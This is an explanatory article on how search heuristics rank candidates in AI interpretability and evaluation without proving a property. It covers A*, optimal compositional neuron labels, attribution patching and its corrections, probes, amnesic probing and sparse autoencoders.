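# Search heuristics in AI interpretability and evaluation: how they point to a property without proving it is there

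## What is a search heuristic, and how does it differ from a test or a proof?

A search heuristic is a quick rule or score that ranks the places where something might be, so that a searcher can start with the most likely ones. It does not guarantee that the thing is in any of those places, or that the lowest-ranked places are empty. Researchers who study AI models depend on search heuristics in interpretability, where they look for the parts of a model that produce a given behaviour, and in evaluation, where they look for an input that makes the model fail. In both cases, there are far more candidates than anyone can test.

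A place that a heuristic ranks highly is a candidate. Researchers then verify it with a more direct test, which usually takes more work. People can confuse the two steps because a high score often looks like a verified result. For example, a neuron with a plausible name seems explained, whether or not anybody has checked the name.

### Heuristics in mathematics and computer science

The word "heuristic" comes from the Greek for "find". In *How to Solve It*, a guide to mathematical problem solving, Pólya (1945) used it for provisional, merely plausible reasoning that helps to discover a solution. One of his suggestions is to look at the unknown and recall a familiar problem with the same unknown. A student who must find the length of a line will think of triangles, and may then look for a triangle in the figure or draw one in. The triangle may not help. Pólya thought that infallible rules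 of discovery were beyond serious research, and he warned readers about heuristic reasoning that "you should not take it for a proof". He wrote that we may use anything that leads to the right idea while devising a plan, but should accept only conclusive arguments while carrying it out.

Three decades later, the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put heuristic search at the centre of a theory of problem solving. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (Newell and Simon, 1976), they described a problem as a test for recognising a solution and a generator of possible solutions. In chess the test is easy because anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. Players and programs therefore have to generate many moves. Their resources are limited and they can examine only a few possibilities, so they rank the moves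 using measures that Newell and Simon called "approximate, and often erroneous" and examine the promising ones early.

Researchers who study AI models often face a similar problem. They can list the components or prompts and have a decent test for any one of them, but they have nowhere near enough time to test them all.

Some heuristics do come with a guarantee. The standard case is A* (read "A star"), an algorithm that finds the cheapest path through a network of points, such as a road map. For each point *n* that it has reached, A* adds the cost so far, *g(n)*, to a heuristic estimate of the cost still to come, *h(n)*:

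$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

A* search always extends the path with the lowest *f*, which is the cost of the path so far plus a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. The heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. In the sliding fifteen puzzle, for example, the number of misplaced tiles is an admissible estimate of the moves still needed, because each misplaced tile has to move at least once.

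Suppose A* has found a route to the goal of length 10, while a half-explored route has covered 4 so far and needs 5 more, for a total of 9. An admissible estimate of the remaining distance can be at most 5. If the estimate is 3, the half-explored route scores 7, which is less than 10, so A* has to follow it before stopping and finds the shorter route. If the estimate were 7, the half-explored route would score 11, and A* would stop with the longer route. The general proof uses the same reasoning, because as long as a shorter route remains unfinished, an admissible estimate keeps its score below the length of any longer route that is already complete.

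Admissibility does not make a search fast. An estimate of zero everywhere is admissible because it never overestimates, but it gives A* no guidance. A*'s guarantee also holds only for the map it is given. If the map lacks a road, A* returns the best path on that map, which may not be the best real one.

### What there is to search in a neural network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations, each of which computes new numbers from those in earlier layers. The numbers that a part of the network produces for a given input are its activations. A component is a part that researchers can test separately, such as a single neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), or a whole layer. By recording activations, researchers can see which components are active on which inputs. To find out how a component affects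 the output, they use an intervention, which means changing the component's activation, for instance by setting it to zero, and measuring how the output changes.

A hypothetical language model with 100 layers of 50,000 neurons each has 5 million neurons. If one intervention takes a tenth of a second, a single machine needs about six days to test every neuron once on one input. Effects may also depend on two neurons acting together, and testing all 12.5 trillion or so pairs would take about 40,000 years at the same speed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are also roughly 10<sup>94</sup> different 20-piece prompts. Running many machines in parallel can cut the single-neuron tests to minutes, but it can't make testing every prompt feasible. Researchers developed shortcuts such as attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many interventions at once, because exhaustive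 testing takes so long.

### Three claims and four grades of support

Suppose researchers suspect that a model gives dangerous instructions when a prompt contains a certain phrase. They would need different evidence to show that the behaviour exists, that the phrase or a particular component of the model causes it, or that no prompt produces it.

A single genuine transcript that shows a behaviour proves that the behaviour exists. Such a transcript is called a witness, and the proof holds whether someone found it by a lucky guess or a systematic search.

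A claim about location needs more evidence, because a transcript containing the phrase does not establish that the phrase caused the behaviour. Researchers have to remove the phrase and see whether the behaviour stops, or change one component's activation and see whether the output changes more than when they make the same change elsewhere.

A claim that a property is absent covers every prompt, but a failed search covers only the prompts that somebody tried. Repeated failures can be evidence of absence, though they never prove it, and how strong that evidence is depends on how the researchers chose the prompts. Proving absence requires either checking every prompt, which is possible only if the set is small enough, or making an argument that covers all of them at once.

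A heuristic can produce false positives, where it ranks a place highly although the property is absent, and false negatives, where it ranks a place low although the property is present. Researchers who test the highly ranked places will find the false positives, after some wasted tests. They will miss the false negatives unless they also test a sample of the low-ranked places, which is the work they hoped to avoid. If they rely on the heuristic to claim that the property is absent, they will therefore be wrong wherever it missed the property.

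Support for any of these claims comes in four grades. A suggestion is only a high score. A verified candidate has passed a more direct test, such as an intervention or a repeated run, which supports a claim about that candidate under the conditions of the test. A statistical bound limits how common something can be. If researchers draw 3,000 prompts at random from a population and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts in that population produce one. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, all 3,000 draws would be clean only about 5% of the time. The bound requires random draws from a specified population, and it does not rule out rarer failures. A certificate is a checkable object, such as a mathematical proof, that establishes a claim over a stated domain. It can show that something is absent, as formal proofs about neural networks do for limited sets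 of inputs.

A certificate is not always the best evidence for a reader's question, because it can prove beyond doubt something other than what the reader wanted to know. The labelling of neurons is an unusually clear example.

### A worked example: naming a neuron

Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to recognisable things, and researchers want to label these neurons automatically. An early method, Network Dissection, labelled each neuron with the single concept that matched it best. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) also allowed labels that combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

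They applied this to ResNet-18, a network that classifies scenes, and looked at the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer. Each of these neurons produces a map of activations over the image, stronger in some places than in others. Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as firing wherever its activation was in its own top 0.5% across the dataset. The dataset came with annotations that marked, pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. A label's score is its intersection over union (IoU) with the neuron. If *N* is the set of locations where the neuron fires and *L* the set where the label holds, then

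$$\text{IoU}(N, L) = \frac{|N \cap L|}{|N \cup L|}$$

A perfect match has an IoU of 1. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) illustrates the score with six locations, and the neuron fires at the first three. One concept holds at locations 1, 2 and 4. The concept and the neuron overlap at two of the four locations where at least one of them is active, so the IoU is 2/4. Another concept holds at 1, 2, 5 and 6 and scores 2/5. Joining the two concepts with AND gives a label that holds only at 1 and 2, which raises the score to 2/3.

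The number of possible labels makes an exhaustive search difficult. With 1,198 concepts, three connectives and at most three concepts per label, there are about 15 billion labels. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. Mu and Andreas used beam search instead. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these by one concept in every permitted way, keeps the best ten results, and repeats this up to a length limit. With up to ten concepts per label, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. But beam search can't return a label whose early stages score too low to be kept.

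La Rosa and Gilpin replaced it with a search in the manner of A*. Since they want the highest score and not the lowest cost, admissibility turns around: the heuristic must never *underestimate* the best IoU that an unfinished label can still reach. To build one, they rewrite the score as

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{I}{|N| + E}$$

where *I* counts the locations that the neuron and the label share, and *E* counts the extras, where the label holds and the neuron does not fire. An estimate that is never too low for *I* and never too high for *E* gives a ceiling on the IoU. Where annotations do not overlap, they can calculate the effect of joining two concepts exactly. Where annotations do overlap, they use bounds. With OR, for instance, the joint label cannot share more locations with the neuron than its two parts do in total. They also compute a floor for each unfinished label. The algorithm throws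 away every label whose ceiling lies below the best floor found so far, and works down from the highest ceiling until nothing remains. Nothing that it threw away could have won.

On the dataset with the most overlapping annotations, the algorithm made estimates for about 128 million possibilities per ResNet-18 neuron but calculated the exact IoU of 47 labels on average. That took about 96 minutes per neuron, slightly less than plain beam search, which calculated nearly 54,000 exact scores. The method slows down when no label fits a neuron well, because few possibilities then have ceilings low enough to be discarded.

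With the true optimum in hand, La Rosa and Gilpin could mark beam search's answers. Limited to three concepts and a beam of five, it gave a different label from the optimal search for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. These percentages overstate the loss a little, since 27% of the differing DenseNet161 labels had the same score as the optimum and only connected the concepts differently. Where the two searches disagreed in ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.073 for beam search and 0.077 for the optimum. Two ResNet-18 neurons show larger gaps:

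| Neuron | Label from beam search | IoU | Optimal label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | (balcony interior OR indoor control tower) OR home dinette | 0.0875 | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior | 0.1001 |
| 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 0.0451 | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.0508 |

The search must have missed the better label for neuron 30 because "table AND dining room" was not in the beam after two concepts. If it had been, the search would have tried adding "OR balcony interior" in the next round and found that label.

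### What the proof of optimality covers

La Rosa and Gilpin proved that no label in the permitted set scores higher on this dataset. Labels in that set take their concepts from a fixed list, use each concept at most once, and grow by one concept at a time up to a length limit. No connective may make a label true where none of its concepts is present. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, had used an earlier admissible heuristic with a narrower guarantee. They proved only that their search finds the best formula inside the beam, which excludes any formula the beam has already dropped.

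Neither proof establishes that neuron 30 detects tables in dining rooms. An IoU of 0.1001 means that, of all the locations where the neuron fires or the label holds, only about a tenth have both, so even the best of some 15 billion labels fits loosely. La Rosa and Gilpin treat a neuron with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable, and they say that optimality describes the solution to a search problem, not interpretability.

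The list of concepts matters at least as much as the search. Network Dissection tries every concept on its list, so it always finds the best one-concept label. For neuron 106 that label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. When Mu and Andreas allowed up to ten concepts, they found a label that combined pitches, courts and baseball fields and had an IoU of 0.17. They concluded that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. A proof that "bullring" was the best one-concept label would have been correct, but anyone who took that label as a description of the neuron would have been misled. Another neuron received the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas judged that it detects vertical rails, but the annotations don't include that concept, so no search over them can return it.

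Even a perfect search over a good list can fail to settle what a neuron responds to. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". These labels differ only for images of a ball pit in a dining room. The dataset has no such image, so they score the same. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second label because it does not exclude an unobserved case. That is sensible, but only a new image of a ball pit in a dining room could show how the neuron responds.

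The label remains a suggestion until somebody runs a test of that kind. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes it as unfortunate that Mu and Andreas did no "groundedness" validation, that is, no separate check of the explanations. They did partly test their labels by using them to design "copy-paste" examples, in which they inserted words or image patches chosen to excite or inhibit particular neurons. They report that the models' predictions changed in predictable ways. This is evidence that some labels carry over to new inputs, but it is weaker evidence about any one neuron, because a pasted patch also affects every other neuron that responds to it. To isolate one neuron's contribution, researchers would have to leave the image unchanged and change that neuron's activation directly.

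## How does a cheap score choose which components to test?

To change one activation in a language model without changing the prompt, researchers usually use activation patching. They start with two prompts that differ in one respect. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair in which the model has to name Barcelona's country in one prompt and Beijing's in the other. Researchers run the model on both prompts and record its activations. Then they rerun the Barcelona prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt, and let the later layers recompute everything that depends on it. If the model then gives "Spain" a much lower probability, the component matters for that answer.

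A metric $\mathcal{L}$ turns the output into one number, for example the negative log-probability of the correct next word. The effect of component $n$ is the change in that number:

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x \text{ with } n \text{ set to } n(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ is the contrasting prompt, and $n(x')$ is the component's activation on the contrasting prompt. Patching can mislead when redundant pathways in the model take over from the patched component, but researchers treat its result as the true value to predict with methods that need less compute.

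Measuring each effect takes another forward pass, a full run of the model. Researchers often also want to know where in the prompt a component matters, so they treat a neuron at each token (word piece) as a separate node. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model from 2022, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a tenth of a second per run, patching them all for a single pair of prompts would take one machine more than eight years.

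### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, estimates these effects without running the patches. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every activation.

To derive the estimate, hold the rest of the prompt fixed and write the metric as a function $M$ of one component's activation. The activation is $a$ on the original prompt and $a + \delta$ on the contrasting one, so the true effect is $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

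$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \text{terms in } \delta^2 \text{ and higher}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the gradient times the change in activation. If the gradient is 0.2 and the activation changes by 3, the estimated effect is 0.6. The estimate is exact if the metric is linear between $a$ and $a+\delta$, and it gets worse as the metric curves more. The method needs two forward passes for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients, however many components there are.

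Kramár and colleagues use these scores to decide what to patch. They score every node, rank the nodes by absolute score, and patch them one at a time from the top until they have used up their budget. They waste one run on each false positive and never patch the false negatives, because those rank too low.

They tested the procedure on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the true effects, then counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the nodes with the largest effects. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, including patching nodes in random order and patching whole blocks of nodes before searching inside the blocks with the largest effects. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text, a case they had expected to be harder.

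### Why a poor estimate can still rank well

These results concern the order of the scores. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, examined their sizes. They scored edges, the connections through which one component's output feeds into another, in a model small enough that they could also patch every edge to measure its true effect. The model's task was to complete the documentation of Python functions. A straight line fitted to the scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27), and the scores were about twice as large as the true effects.

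The same scores still helped to recover circuits, the sets of components and connections (edges) that produce a behaviour. Earlier researchers had worked out circuits for three tasks by hand. On two of them, the highest-scoring edges matched those circuits better than the edges chosen by ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which tests edges by actually patching them. Syed and colleagues point out that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, so the result is stronger evidence of agreement with earlier researchers than that the edges are correct.

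R² penalises every error in the estimated size of an effect, but a search uses the estimates only to rank components, and it needs only the components with the largest effects to rank near the top. Even inaccurate estimates can often achieve this, because a few components tend to have far larger effects than the rest. Suppose two components have true effects of 0.80 and 0.40, and a thousand others have effects of about 0.004. If attribution patching gives the two large ones scores of 0.20 and 0.90, both scores are badly wrong and their order is reversed. A researcher who patches the ten highest-scoring components will still test both large ones, unless the small components also have inflated scores.

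Results in Zhang and Wang (2026), *When Attribution Patching Lies*, fit this explanation. One of their tasks was indirect object identification, in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They ranked the 384 attention heads of Pythia-410M by the effect that attribution patching estimated and by true effect. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.35, which means they ordered about two in three pairs of heads the same way, compared with one in two by chance. Yet attribution patching had a perfect score on their measure of how well a ranking recovers the top five heads.

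The choice of metric can make the ranking useless. The ACDC paper recommended Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output has moved from its original output. This divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. As Syed and colleagues explain, every attribution score is then zero too, whatever the components do.

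### Important components with scores near zero

Even with a better metric, a flat slope can still cause the score to miss individual components. Kramár and colleagues found that this happens in attention heads. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one, and a function called the softmax turns the results into weights between 0 and 1. These weights determine how much the head reads from each position. If one position already has nearly all the weight, the attention is saturated. A small change in that position's key then makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero, but a large change may still move most of the weight to other positions.

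When only one key changes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, which makes the failure easy to calculate. If patching moves $a$ from 6 to −1, the output $\sigma(a)$ falls from 0.998 to 0.269, so the true effect is −0.729. The slope at $a = 6$ is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of −7 gives an estimate of −0.017, which is more than forty times too small.

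Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the softmax exactly. They compute the new attention weights for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the sigmoid example, the rest of the network does nothing, so the corrected estimate would be exactly −0.729. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

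They also found components whose direct effect on the output is nearly cancelled by an opposite indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and recalculates the scores each time. It then adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose a network has eleven layers and the component's whole indirect effect runs through a single later layer. The score is 1.00 with that layer blocked, 0 with the component's own layer blocked, and still 0.01 with any of the other nine blocked. The sum is 1.09, so the final score is 0.109. It is close to the true total only by coincidence,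 but it is about ten times higher than the original score. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results.

Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP\*. On the Barcelona and Beijing pair, most of the improvement for attention nodes came from the exact softmax. GradDrop raised the ranking of three neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio of each neuron's direct effect to its total effect, since a high ratio indicates cancellation. Two of the three had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, against a median of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain its low score. GradDrop helps less over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

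### Bounding what the search missed

Kramár and colleagues say plainly that AtP\* can still miss important nodes. To find out how large a missed effect could be, they set aside the nodes with the highest scores, 1,024 of them in their examples, and sample the remainder. They draw random subsets, putting each node in with a small fixed probability (1% or 3% when they tested subset sampling as a search method), and patch all the nodes in a subset at once. For each node $n$ they then compare the average effect of the subsets that contained it with the average effect of those that did not:

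$$\hat{I}(n) = \bar{i}_{+}(n) - \bar{i}_{-}(n)$$

If patching subsets of nodes changes the metric by an average of 0.42 when the subset includes a given node and 0.40 when it doesn't, that node's estimated effect is 0.02. Every run provides evidence about every node, so this method takes much less compute than patching nodes one by one.

To get a bound, they pick a threshold $\theta$ and ask how surprising the data would be if the node's true effect were that large. The test statistic is

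$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{i}_{+}(n) - \bar{i}_{-}(n)|}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the difference. A large $t$ means that the observed difference is well below $\theta$ and that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. They repeat the test for every remaining node and keep the worst result, because the claim that no missed node reaches $\theta$ is only as strong as the evidence about the most doubtful node. The lowest $\theta$ that passes at, say, 99% confidence is the bound.

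In one of the paper's examples, the top 1,024 nodes left out one with a fairly large effect, and the bound fell to the size of that effect reasonably early. In another, which averaged over a set of prompts, the top 1,024 left out no node with a large effect, and the bound kept falling with more samples. Running the diagnostic over a set of prompts takes relatively little compute because each sample can use a different prompt pair, so the compute does not multiply with the number of pairs.

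Like the bound on failure rates from 3,000 clean prompts, this bound needs random draws from a specified population, but it also needs effects to add up, so that patching a subset of nodes changes the metric by about the sum of the effects of patching each one alone. Kramár and colleagues show that if nodes interact in pairs, the estimate for a node is off by the sampling probability times the sum of its interactions. Smaller subsets therefore reduce the error, but nobody knows the interactions in advance. The test also assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed, which they say "tended to be true on inspection". The bound covers only single nodes on the chosen prompts, so it does not rule out two nodes that matter only when both change.

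### Flagging estimates that are likely to be wrong

AtP\* repairs two known failures. Zhang and Wang look for unreliable estimates in general, by calculating the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + \Phi$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. $\Phi$ is whatever remains. The full matrix would be enormous, but they need only its product with $\delta$, and a second backward pass can supply that. They define a reliability score as the size of the curvature term relative to the first-order estimate $\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$:

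$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

The name is slightly confusing, because a high score means low reliability. At a score of 0.1, curvature would change the estimate by a tenth, and at 1 it could double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

Zhang and Wang also prove an error bound. If the Hessian changes along the path at a rate of at most $L_3$, then $|\Phi|$ is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$. When this remainder is small compared with the curvature term, the relative error of attribution patching must be close to $\tilde{R}$. In a real model, however, $L_3$ can only be estimated. Zhang and Wang measured the Hessian at three points along each path, which can understate $L_3$. With that estimate, the bound held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The theorem is sound, but the bound isn't guaranteed to hold in a particular case when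 $L_3$ is estimated this way.

The Screen–Flag–Fix procedure screens all components with attribution patching, flags those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold such as 0.3, and corrects their estimates by adding the curvature term.

In the sigmoid example, the curvature term is −0.060 and the first-order estimate is −0.017, so $\tilde{R}$ is about 3.5 and the procedure flags the component. Adding the two terms gives −0.077, still only about a tenth of the true effect. At $a = 6$ the curve is so flat that its second derivative is tiny as well, and almost all of the drop happens further along, where neither derivative was measured. For such cases Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and recalculate both terms at the start of each. Five steps bring the estimate to −0.755:

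| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.017 |
| One-step curvature correction | −0.077 |
| Five-step correction | −0.755 |
| True effect | −0.729 |

A flagged component can also be unimportant. If $a$ moves up from 6 to 13 instead, the reliability score is still 3.5, but the true effect is only 0.002. The flag shows that the estimate is unreliable, and only patching the component can show whether it matters.

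In real models the results were mixed in much the same way. Zhang and Wang took the five heads with the largest true effects and measured the average error in their estimates, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
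| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |

On Pythia-410M, using one step made the error more than twice as large, because the activations moved too far for the expansion to be accurate. On factual completion, most of the error remained even with five steps. Finer steps would probably not help much there, since integrated gradients also stopped at 40.57%. That method adds up slopes along the whole path and should approach the exact effect.

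The reliability score catches most bad estimates but also raises many false alarms. In 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The score separated good estimates from bad ones much better when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest effects, which matter least in a search.

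A flag can identify an important head that attribution patching ranks too low. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated words, and patching ranks it seventh of 144 for the indirect-object task, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who patched only the top 20 heads by that estimate would have found 19 of the 20 most important heads and missed this one. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold for a flag. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404, about half the true value, which moved the head up to 12th place.

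Zhang and Wang report that selective correction on GPT-2's indirect-object task achieves 97% of the benefit of correcting everything with 28% of the computation. This saving is harder to follow, because the reliability score contains the same curvature term as the one-step correction, so anyone who has the score has already computed what the correction needs. Flagging components can save computation only when the correction itself requires more, as the five-step version does.

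Their comparison with AtP\* is also hard to interpret. They report that one-step correction reduced the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M by 77%, compared with 34% for AtP\*. But they had to write their own version of AtP\*. They also describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues' method blocks gradients through each layer in turn, regardless of the layer's activations.

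### Correcting estimates from a few exact measurements

A researcher can also patch a flagged component directly. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a single Hessian product took about as long as 15 exact patches on one task. Zhang and Wang had reported a much smaller overhead, which they credited to calculating one product for all components at once. But a shared product mixes each component's own curvature with its interactions with all the others, and separating the two takes more products.

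Guided-AP, a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, runs a limited number of exact patches. Each patch replaces one component's estimated effect with its true effect. The difference between the two may also help to correct the estimates for unpatched components. This correction works on a single prompt if the estimates for many components are off in the same direction.

They make 256 exact measurements in each layer. They sort the neurons by estimated effect, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure eight neurons from each group. They then add the median error of these 64 estimates, as a correction, to every estimate they do not check. They use the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. The baseline takes the same amount of time but uses all of it to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

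In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than this baseline's across three tasks. In the larger Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover 1% of the neurons in a layer, it was 14% to 18% lower. The improvement depended on which neurons were measured. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the remaining estimates worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the average error in two of them. The errors of top-ranked components are a poor guide to the errors of the rest, even though those components are the natural ones to verify.

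They also compared several methods on 30 sets of indirect-object prompts in Gemma-2-9B. Error here is the total error as a share of the total true effect, and time is per layer:

| Method | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| AtP\*, then patching the largest estimates | 1.286% | 3.46 |
| One-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
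| Five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer. A researcher with two minutes can patch every neuron in one layer for one prompt, and so does not need a heuristic at that scale. They do need one to search dozens of layers, many token positions and hundreds of prompts.

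Guided-AP's advantage in this table comes from the thousands of neurons that nobody checked. The correction adds the same number to all their estimates, which leaves their order from most negative to most positive unchanged, so it does little to help a search. Both Guided-AP and the baseline found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The correction is useful mainly to someone who needs the sizes of the effects, for instance to add them up.

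Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt, and Zhang and colleagues tried to learn them in advance. They studied attention heads in two Qwen models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts for each task and model. They then used each head's past errors to correct its estimated average effect over new prompts and to choose which heads to patch on each new prompt.

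To correct a head's average estimate, researchers need to know the direction of the error as well as its size. If the estimate is off by 0.10, a correction of 0.15 in the right direction halves the error, but a correction of 0.25, or any correction in the wrong direction, increases it. To choose which heads to patch, they need only the size of the error. For example, if a head's estimate is 0.3 too high on half the prompts and 0.3 too low on the other half, its average error is zero and no fixed correction helps, but the head is worth patching every time because the error is large on every prompt.

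On factual completion, the learned corrections cut the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79%, without any measurements on the new prompts. On the indirect-object task, the corrections raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured each head mostly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and the errors in those estimates may not be typical.

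Learning what to patch gave equally uneven results. In projections for an analysis of 10,000 prompts, with 16 patches per prompt and the computation for learning included, it reduced the average error on the indirect-object task by 12% in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. Learning also needs many prompts to make up for the computation it uses. For an analysis of 1,000 prompts, patching the largest estimates did better in 108 of 120 comparisons, and a learned choice did better in none.

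## What do tools that read a model's internal states suggest, and what do they leave open?

Attribution patching can lead researchers to an important component, but it does not show what information that component carries. Other tools turn activations into something people can read, such as a yes-or-no prediction, a labelled feature, a list of words or a few paragraphs of English.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes locating an internal representation from interpreting it. Researchers may know where a representation occurs and what happens when they change it, but not what it means. Tools that read activations often leave researchers in the opposite position, where they have a meaning for a pattern but nobody has measured its effect.

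### Probes: information that a model holds but may not use

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for the language of a text, researchers run the model on many Spanish and French passages and record the activation $h$ at one layer for each passage. They label each activation with the passage's language and fit a set of weights $w$ and an offset $b$:

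$$p(\text{Spanish}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

They then test the probe on passages it wasn't trained on. If it predicts the language correctly, the activations at that layer differ between Spanish and French in a way that a weighted sum can detect. A trained probe needs only one such sum per activation, so researchers can use it to scan very large amounts of text.

A probe needs labels, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, so it can find only a property that somebody has already thought of. It may also learn something other than the intended property. If most of the Spanish passages were about football, a probe meant to detect Spanish would score well by detecting football. A probe can even score well on an untrained network, because the activations carry information about the input even when the weights are random.

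A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the property. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call probes correlational for this reason. Suppose a model reads hotel reviews and its activation consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for Spanish and −1 for French, and the second measures how positive the review is. If the later layers calculate a star rating from the second number alone, a probe can read the language perfectly from the first number, but changing the first number never changes the rating.

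Amnesic probing tests for use by removing the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They train a linear probe and then delete the part of each activation that lies along the probe's weights:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

That probe no longer works on $h'$, but other directions may still carry the property. So they train a new probe on what remains, delete its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than guessing. Then they let the model continue from the altered activations and measure how its predictions change. In the hotel example, one deletion removes the information about language, and the star ratings stay the same.

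Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. Probes could decode both parts of speech and phrase boundaries from BERT's internal states. Removing the part-of-speech information made BERT's predictions much worse, while removing the phrase-boundary information made almost no difference. Across the properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing that property affected BERT's predictions.

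The test can damage unrelated information when it deletes many directions, so the researchers compared the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions. It may also remove a property correlated with the intended one. Because it removes only what a linear probe can find, a model whose behaviour does not change may still use the property in some other form.

### SAE features and their labels

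A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels for its training. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for most features on any given input. In a standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

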